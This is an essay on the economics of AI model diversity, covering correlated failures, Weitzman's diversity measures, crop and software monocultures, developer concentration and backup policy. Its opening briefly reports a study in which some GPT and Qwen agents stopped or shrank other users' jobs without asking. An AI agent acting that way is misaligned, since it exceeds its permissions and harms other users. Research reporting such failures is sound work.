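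In the budget setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. In the food and travel setting, agents often placed the order before reading a message that contained the request.

Paliskara and colleagues varied the number of agents and not the number of models, so their results are not evidence against a diverse ecosystem. They report results separately for each model, with the coordinator and the team both running on it. The coordinator did better because it saw every request and could weigh one against another, which would also be true of a coordinator that consulted three companies' models. A society with only one model could still have a billion agents interfering with each other. Most of the remedies did not involve the choice of model.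 In the clinic, telling each agent to book a same-day visit and to act on whatever it heard raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's 84% across the same scenarios. Whether a team of different models would coordinate better or worse than a team of copies is an open question.

### One system that experts can guard

Computer security experts had a similar argument about Microsoft Windows twenty years ago. In *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), seven of them warned that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. They wrote that "the goal must be to break the monoculture" (quoted in *The Cost of Principle*, 2003). Dan Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of a security company after the report came out, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

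The technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave two reasons why common software suffers more from viruses. Such software is a more attractive target, and a virus spreads faster when most of the machines it reaches run the program it attacks. Suppose an infected computer tries to infect two others before someone cleans it. If 90% of computers run the vulnerable program, each infection leads to 1.8 more on average and the outbreak grows. At 40%, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. Diversity can therefore limit how far the damage from a single failure spreads. The same could apply to a malicious instruction that passes from one AI agent to the next, if it works on some models but not on others.

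The US Air Force nevertheless decided to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports on a workshop about this plan, which sorted attacks into three classes:

- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone has set up a machine. Experts can lock down one standard setup, but if every machine is different, at least one is likely to have a mistake.
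- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, because every machine has the same flaw.
- Trust attacks exploit the access that one machine has to others. Diversity makes these worse, because one weak machine can open up the whole network.

The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead, partly because configuration attacks were probably the most common. It also recommended software that randomly rearranges itself in each computer's memory, so that an attack written for one copy usually just crashes another. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) also defended combining a monoculture with this kind of automatic diversity. Something similar is possible with AI models. Giving copies of one model different roles made their errors somewhat less correlated in a prediction market, and it costs far less than training another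 model.

Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, still considered monocultures dangerous in *Software Monoculture* (2010), but wrote that the original argument had played down the drawbacks of diversity. A company with two operating systems has to divide its expertise between them, and a network is only as secure as its weakest part. He also thought that "two is little better than one", which seems to contradict the arithmetic of all-fail harms, where a second independent model lowers the risk from 10% to 1%. That arithmetic applies to random accidents, but an attacker can prepare a separate attack for each system. A second system may then double the attacker's work without making success ten times less likely.

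Dividing expertise matters for AI because safety testing is expensive. Suppose a given testing budget could produce either one model that fails one time in 30 or three models that each fail one time in ten. For any-fail harms, the single model is far safer. For all-fail harms, three independent models are safer (0.1% compared with 3.3%), but the advantage disappears once r exceeds about a third, and most measured correlations between AI models are higher than that. The example favors the single model because it assumes that tripling the testing removes two-thirds of the failures. Testers who all examine the same model may keep finding the same problems.

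A single system is also easier to repair, since one update can fix every copy, but an update can fail too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* notes that a CrowdStrike executive had warned a month earlier against systems that risk "crumbling from a single point of failure".

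### Few developers or many

The strongest argument for having few frontier developers is that if one badly designed model could cause a catastrophe (an any-fail harm), every additional developer adds another chance of it happening. In 2020, AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* suggested that developing AGI (AI that can do whatever people can) was much more likely to end in an existential catastrophe if more than a small number of well-resourced groups could build it.

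Competition may also make each developer less careful. Suppose a lone developer has a 10% chance of a serious failure, and haste raises this to 15% for each of three competitors. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 39%, compared with 27% if each had stayed at 10%. Even harms that occur only when all three fail become more likely than with the lone developer once r exceeds about 0.66.

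The essayist Scott Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause in AI development. In case that fails, *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) defends a fallback in which the leading companies that take safety seriously agree to stop just short of superintelligence, then use their lead over less careful rivals to make the next model safe. ("SURA" is his name for the opposing view that such companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness.) How long they could pause depends on how far behind the next company is, so under this plan a fast follower makes everyone less safe, even if its model is good and cheap.

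Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied a month later in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that the fallback is much the same as openly nationalistic plans to win the race, because both tell the people who consider themselves the good ones to build dangerous AI first. His test is whether the world would be better if everyone acted on the same rule. If several companies each believe they are the responsible one, a rule of extending one's lead makes them all hurry. He claims only medium confidence in this and has some sympathy for open-model developers in China and elsewhere. His objection applies to a race among a few developers as much as to one among many.

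*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, compares having several projects with having one. Merging them would reduce racing among Western companies, but it could also prompt China to speed up. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money for defending them, but it would attract more determined spies. Competition can also improve safety when companies examine each other's models and customers prefer safer products. Forethought is very unsure whether a merger would be good or bad, but tentatively guesses it would be bad because one project would hold too much power. For example, fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice that someone had built a secret loyalty into the model. That is an all-fail harm, since a single expert who notices can raise the alarm.

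A Western merger would also leave other developers in place. If five independent developers each have a 10% chance of causing an any-fail harm, the total risk is 41%. Merging three of them into one with the same 10% chance leaves three developers and reduces the total risk to 27%, which is still above the 10% risk from a single developer.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, prefers many models for a reason similar to Forethought's. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) contrasts a single AI built by the most trustworthy people with a "messy" world of many, and puts the burden of proof on those who want the single one. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) calls concentrated power the greatest risk, and argues that wide access helps defenders secure their own systems and that developers should use their models to check one another's. Naam said he would change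 his mind if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk".

That condition describes an any-fail harm, so much of the disagreement is about whether other models could stop one that goes wrong. If they can't, three independent models that each have a 10% chance of failing carry a 27.1% risk of harm, compared with 10% for a single model. If two sound models can contain a third, the risk falls to 2.8%, but only if the two don't share the third's flaw. If failures are correlated at r = 0.75, about the correlation between two leading models on financial documents, at least two of the three fail 8.2% of the time, only slightly better than a single model.

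## Valuing and paying for differences between models

Someone who wants protection against shared failure needs a measure of diversity that adds little for a near-copy of an existing model and a lot for a very different one. The love-of-variety factor counts both equally, and economists have not agreed on a replacement. In their survey *Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe call the measurement of product diversity "largely unresolved" since Dixit and Stiglitz's paper. The best-developed ideas come from conservation, where people must decide which species to save with limited money.

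### Distance from the nearest relative

Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, showed how to build the diversity of a whole collection from the distances between pairs of its members. Each new member adds its distance from the nearest one already there. The total can depend on the order in which members join, so Weitzman takes the order that makes it largest:

W(S) = the largest value, over all members i, of W(S without i) + d(i, S without i)

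Here W(S) is the diversity of the collection S, and d is the distance from member i to its nearest relative among the rest.

When the concern is shared failure, 1 − r is a natural measure of the distance between two models. Suppose that A and B are near-copies with an r of 0.9, and that C, trained on different data, has an r of 0.3 with each of them. If a single model has a diversity of 1, then A and B together have 1.1, A and C have 1.7, and all three have 1.8. Adding B to A and C therefore increases diversity by 0.1, while adding C to A and B increases it by 0.7.

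Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve*, applied the measure to the world's 15 crane species, using genetic distances and experts' guesses about each species' chance of dying out in the wild within 50 years. The experts put that chance at 35% for the whooping crane and 1% for the sandhill crane. But the whooping crane has four close relatives and the sandhill crane has none, so a small increase in the sandhill crane's chance of survival added about two and a half times as much expected diversity as the same increase for the whooping crane.

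Another of Weitzman's results applies to backups. Two species of crowned crane are closely related to each other and only distantly related to other cranes, so losing both would be much worse than losing one. The endangered species had a 19% chance of extinction and the secure one had a 6% chance, which gives a 1.14% chance of losing both. If conservationists could make the secure species one percentage point safer by making the endangered one a percentage point less safe, the chance of losing both would fall to 1%. In the same way, a company with two independent backups gains more from improving the more reliable one, if a percentage point of reliability costs the same for either.

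To use this measure for AI, researchers would have to run all the models on the same large set of realistic tasks and record which tasks each model fails. Even then, a high score wouldn't mean the collection was useful. A model that answered at random would have an r of about 0 with every other model and would add as much diversity as possible. Weitzman deliberately left direct benefits, such as a bird's beauty, out of the measure and suggested adding them separately. For AI models, researchers would have to add accuracy in the same way.

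Distances between pairs can also fail to reveal a weakness that a whole group shares. To adapt a geometric example from Nehring and Puppe, suppose four developers each choose between two suppliers for each of data, cloud hosting, chips and testing. In one group, every pair of developers differs in exactly two of these choices, and all four use the same cloud host. In another group, every pair also differs in exactly two, but no supplier serves all four. Any measure based on the number of differences between pairs gives both groups the same score, but the cloud host's failure can stop all four developers in the first group.

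Nehring and Puppe instead give each attribute a weight and define a collection's value as the total weight of the attributes that at least one member has. If each attribute is "gets this case right", the collection's value is the share of cases that at least one model gets right, and the remaining share is the all-fail risk. In Chen's mathematics test, no existing model solved 17 of the 330 problems. A new model that solved five of those 17 would add 1.5 percentage points, while one that solved only problems other models already could would add nothing, even if it wrote in a completely new style.

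I think this comes closest to what an insurance buyer wants. It still depends on someone being able to recognize the right answer when the models disagree, and on the test containing the kinds of cases that will matter, though the most dangerous failures may be ones nobody has thought to test.

### Adjusting for similarity

None of these calculations uses market shares, although ten distinct models offer little protection if nearly everyone relies on one. Leinster and Cobbold's *Measuring diversity* combines shares with similarities. They object that standard indices rate six species of barnacle as highly as six very different species.

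In its simplest form, their measure is the reciprocal of the average similarity between two randomly chosen individuals. For AI, we can pick two answers at random from all those that people receive, and set their similarity to 1 if the same model wrote both and r if different models did. If A, B and C each write a third of the answers and r is 1/2, the average similarity is 2/3 and the diversity is 1.5. For n models with equal shares and the same r between every pair, the diversity is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), the effective number of independent models.

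| Models in equal use | Number | Weitzman's measure | Similarity-adjusted diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B (near-copies) | 2 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| A and C (unlike) | 2 | 1.7 | 1.54 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Adding B to A and C raises Weitzman's measure slightly but lowers the similarity-adjusted one, because with the three models in equal use, two-thirds of answers come from near-copies, compared with half before. Weitzman's measure is therefore better for judging what is available in an emergency, and similarity-adjusted diversity is better for judging how exposed users are today.

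The general formula has a parameter q that sets how much weight common models get relative to rare ones. Let sᵢ be model i's share of use, and let uᵢ be the average similarity between model i and a randomly chosen answer. Then

D = (s₁u₁^(q−1) + … + sₙuₙ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

The reciprocal in the table is the case q = 2. If we treat different models as having nothing in common, uᵢ is simply sᵢ and the formula becomes

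D = (s₁^q + … + sₙ^q)^(1/(1−q))

With equal shares, this D is just the number of models. Leinster and Cobbold call the assumption behind it "naive". The CES index makes the same assumption. If all models have the same price and we set q equal to the CES exponent ρ, a little algebra gives

V = (E/p) × D^(1/(σ−1))

for any division of use among the models. Dixit and Stiglitz's formula thus values a count in which every model is wholly distinct, and σ sets how much that count is worth.

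The assumption matters most when someone can relabel products. In one of Leinster and Cobbold's examples, biologists split a species that makes up 60% of a community into two equal ones. On a measure that depends only on the most common type, diversity doubles from 1.67 to 3.33 if the new species count as wholly distinct. If their similarity is 0.9, diversity rises only to about 1.75. An AI company could likewise double its apparent contribution to diversity by selling one model under two names.

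Applying the formula to the market would require measuring r on the work people do, weighted by how often they do it. But the formula works with any measure of similarity, so an official could also use the overlap in users' tastes. The brisk and warm versions of one model might then score close to 2, even though they always fail together. No single number can measure both the benefit of suiting different tastes and the benefit of having models that fail on different tasks, because the two depend on different kinds of similarity.

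### When popularity creates the danger

So far r has been a fixed fact about two models. Weitzman (2000), in *Economic Profitability Versus Ecological Entropy*, considers crops, where relying on one variety makes it more likely to fail. The more widely farmers grow a crop, the more strains of parasite evolve to live on it. If it covers B fields, Weitzman supposes that the number of dangerous strains is kB^z, a relationship that ecologists find between the size of a habitat and the number of species in it, usually with z between about 0.24 and 0.34. Each strain has a small probability ε of destroying any given field, and fields die independently. The world loses the crop if every field dies:

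chance of losing the crop = [1 − (1 − ε)^(kB^z)]^B

If z = 0.3 and the other constants are chosen so that a crop grown in a single field is lost 39% of the time, the chance of losing it with ten fields is 1%. With 1,000 fields it is about five in a billion, because so many fields would have to die at once. But the chance then rises sharply, to 2.7% with 10,000 fields and 99% with 100,000, because the extra parasites eventually outweigh the protection from having more fields.

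A farmer deciding what to plant considers prices and the risk to his own harvest. He ignores the tiny increase in risk that his extra field imposes on everyone else who grows the crop, so farmers together plant too much of it. Weitzman's remedy is a tax on widely grown crops or a subsidy for rare ones. When ε is very small, the difference between the ideal taxes on crops i and j is

tᵢ − tⱼ = λ × ln(sᵢ/sⱼ)

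where s is each crop's share in the ideal mix and λ (lambda) is the value society places on security. If the ideal mix were 60% of one crop and 6% of another, the tax on the first would be higher by 2.3λ. Market prices can't reveal λ, because no farmer pays for the security of the whole system.

Weitzman also concludes that society should keep a little of every variety, however unprofitable. A rare crop attracts few parasites and can be used to start again if the others fail. Storing viable seed works as well as planting it. The nearest equivalent for AI is a stored copy of an open model. Keeping one costs very little, but using it in an emergency also takes chips and people who know how to run it.

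The comparison with crops fits deliberate attacks best, because a popular model, like popular software, is a more attractive target. Researchers would have to measure how the number of working attacks grows with a model's use, and how quickly developers fix them. If z were 0.3, doubling a model's use would produce 23% more working attacks. AI copies would lack the crop's safety in numbers, because an attack that works on one copy usually works on all of them. One update can also repair them all.

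The crop model doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, such as a false belief that an AI picked up from its training data, because these don't become more common when more people use the AI. It also assumes that different crops fail independently. Weitzman acknowledges that related crops often share diseases and that allowing for this would require a more complicated formula.

### What competition rewards

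Markets might produce enough variety among models without taxes or subsidies. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, argues that competition encourages people who make things with AI to produce different results, and therefore to use different models. In the word game Scattergories, for example, players might have to name a fish that begins with S, and they score only if nobody else gives the same answer. A player who knows that a rival is using ChatGPT has a reason to use a different model.

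In one of Raghavan's examples, two producers each choose between a type of content worth 3 and another worth 2, and split the value if they choose the same type. A producer without a rival would always make the first type, but under competition each makes it 80% of the time. The expected total value, counting each type once, is 3 if both always make the first type, 3.6 under competition and 3.8 at the social optimum, where each makes the first type 60% of the time.

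Raghavan proves that these results hold generally in the model. More competitors, or heavier penalties for similarity, make output more diverse, but still less diverse than the social optimum. When language models played Scattergories, which model did best depended on how strong the competition was, and Raghavan's findings suggest that "worse" models would still win some of the market. A developer can therefore profit from being different even if its model scores lower on standard tests.

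But this incentive exists only where customers reward novelty. An advertising agency loses business if its slogans resemble a rival's. An accountant loses nothing by giving the same correct answer as every other accountant, or even the same wrong answer, until someone notices the error. Competition among agencies creates demand for models with different ideas, but those models may still make the same mistakes.

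Turegeldinova, Amralinova and colleagues (2025), in *AI as a Centripetal Technology*, reach a gloomier conclusion about products made with AI. They assume that as AI improves, conventional products become cheap to make, original ones become relatively expensive, and the fixed cost of access to models and computing rises. Products then become more alike, prices and margins fall, and fewer firms can cover their fixed costs. They cite a study of Italian restaurants, whose social media posts became 2% to 15% less similar after Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. In this model, AI makes it harder to escape competition by being different, which Raghavan's producers can do. Which force is stronger probably varies by industry.

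Having more models to choose from can even make users worse off. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which two platforms each offer one model to two equally large groups of users, who go to whichever platform serves them better. The table shows how well each model serves each group.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
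| Group B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

When there are only two models, one platform offers Model 1 and the other Model 2, and users get an average of 0.85. When Model 3 appears, the platform serving Group A switches to it for a small gain. The other platform can then keep Group B to itself with Model 2, or adopt Model 3 and get half of both groups, which is slightly better for it. Both platforms end up with Model 3, and the average falls to 0.84. This small loss arises because platforms decide which models users can reach. If users could choose among all three models directly, the average would be 0.855.

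Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, show a different way users can end up worse off. Their model has a single AI service and a forum like Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. The AI's answers get worse as its training data ages, and the forum gets worse as people leave it. In one example, a freshly trained AI is worth 3 to each user and a full forum is worth 1. If the company never retrains the AI, users are ahead in total for six rounds and behind after that, because the AI is out of date and the forum is much less active. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that even the training schedule that earns the company the most can leave users worse off than if the AI had never existed.

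The paper's model has only one AI service, so it can't show whether adding a second would help, but it is relevant to insurance. A community of human experts is probably further from any AI model than two AI models are from each other, so it would add a great deal to Weitzman's measure of diversity. The market can let that community shrink because each person who leaves ignores the loss to those who stay.

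### The most accurate model and everyone else

A company that buys the most accurate model is in much the same position as Weitzman's farmer. Suppose that 100 banks use AI to judge risks, and that Model A fails 5% of the time and Model B 6%, independently of each other. A bank loses $1 million when its own model fails. The wider economy also loses $10,000 times the square of the number of banks whose models fail at the same time, or $100 million if all 100 do.

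Every bank chooses A. The banks' own expected losses are then $5 million, and the wider economy's are another $5 million. A single bank that moved to B would lose an extra $10,000 on average and save the wider economy about $93,000, but nobody would pay it to move. Total expected losses are lowest, at $8.3 million, when about 40 banks use B.

This argument for diversity depends heavily on r, but not on σ or on the gap between prices and running costs that justifies Grossman and colleagues' subsidy for backup suppliers. If r between the models is 0.75 instead of 0, the best number of banks on B falls to about 12 and the saving shrinks from $1.7 million to about $40,000. Forcing half the banks to use B would then do more harm than good.

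elmerdata (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture*, a blog post, points out that an individual buyer can't even assess this risk, because it depends on what everyone else has bought. A regulator could find out by asking each bank which models it uses and for what.

### What each reason would fund

An agency with money for diversity would choose different projects depending on which benefit it wanted.

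| Project | Love of variety | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| A new personality for an existing model | Yes, if many users prefer it | No |
| An equally good model with different training data, which users can't tell from the original | No | Yes, if it makes different mistakes |
| A specialized model for rare diseases | Yes | Only if it is right where general models are wrong |
| A second data center for the same model | No | Yes, but only against outages |
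| A stored open model, with staff who can run it | No | Yes, if it still works when current models fail |

Love of variety is a reason to fund models that users find different, while insurance is a reason to fund independent data, training methods, suppliers and infrastructure, even if users notice no difference. A project can serve both aims, but the agency would have to check each one separately. It could learn from users' choices whether they value the variety. To assess the insurance, it would need to test which models fail together and list what their developers share.

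The simplest policy is to buy from several vendors. A government department that wants models suited to each team's work can let each team choose its favorite. If it wants protection against one model's errors, it should judge a second vendor by how often its model is right when the first one is wrong. On the financial passages described earlier, GPT-6 Astra was right on only 8 of the 35 that Claude Fable 5.1 got wrong. The department would also have to use both models on the same important cases, because if each model handled half of them, no answer would be checked against the other model's.

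Financial regulators have begun to describe the risk in similar terms. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead traders to take "increasingly correlated positions", according to elmerdata's quotations from its report. The causes it gave included wide use of a few models or data sets and "convergence on very similar model designs". A rule that only counted suppliers would miss this convergence. According to elmerdata, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, wrote in June 2026 that supervisors need to see enough to detect correlated exposures and herding that models cause.

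The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, regulates financial firms' dependence on technology suppliers. Before signing a contract for an important function, a bank must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already relies on it or on closely connected companies. Banks must also prepare and test plans for leaving such suppliers. These duties address outages, bankruptcies and disputes well. But two unconnected suppliers can sell models that make the same mistakes, so a bank could satisfy the rules on concentration and still have little protection against those mistakes. A supervisor could close part of this gap by testing the models that banks use on the same difficult cases and publishing how often more than one fails on the same case.

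Support for open or public models can increase variety or provide insurance, depending on what it funds. Turegeldinova and colleagues recommend shared computing and fair access to models so that more firms can enter. If the new firms all build on one shared model, customers get more varied products, but a flaw in that model can affect all of them. Shared computing that lets developers train on different data could provide both variety and insurance. An open model trained largely on a leading company's outputs would protect against an outage at that company, but not against errors learned from those outputs. Openness also makes any-fail harms harder to stop, because developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

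Tested backups usually cost much less than new models. A hospital could switch off its main AI supplier for one day each year to see whether the replacement works, whether it depends on the same network, and whether staff know how to use it. Doctors could also read some scans without AI throughout the year. By Weitzman's reasoning, these unaided readings are like a small planting of a very different crop. They also prevent the kind of decline that Taitler and Ben-Porat describe in the forum.

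Training another frontier model only for insurance is much harder to justify than keeping an older one available, since creating a model can cost billions of dollars, including research. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a flaw disables every leading model long enough to do serious damage. A stored older model that would still work in half of those cases lowers the chance to 2.5%. If keeping it ready costs $100 million a year, it is worth having when the damage would exceed $4 billion. A new model that costs $5 billion a year and would work in nine cases out of ten lowers the chance to 0.5%, so it is worth creating when the damage would exceed $111 billion. If the stored model is already in place and the two fail independently, the threshold for the new one doubles to $222 billion.

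A new model that shared its rivals' data and worked in only a quarter of those cases would have a threshold of $400 billion, even without the stored model. The thresholds for a new model would all be lower if customers liked it enough to pay part of its cost, because its value as insurance would then have to cover only the rest.
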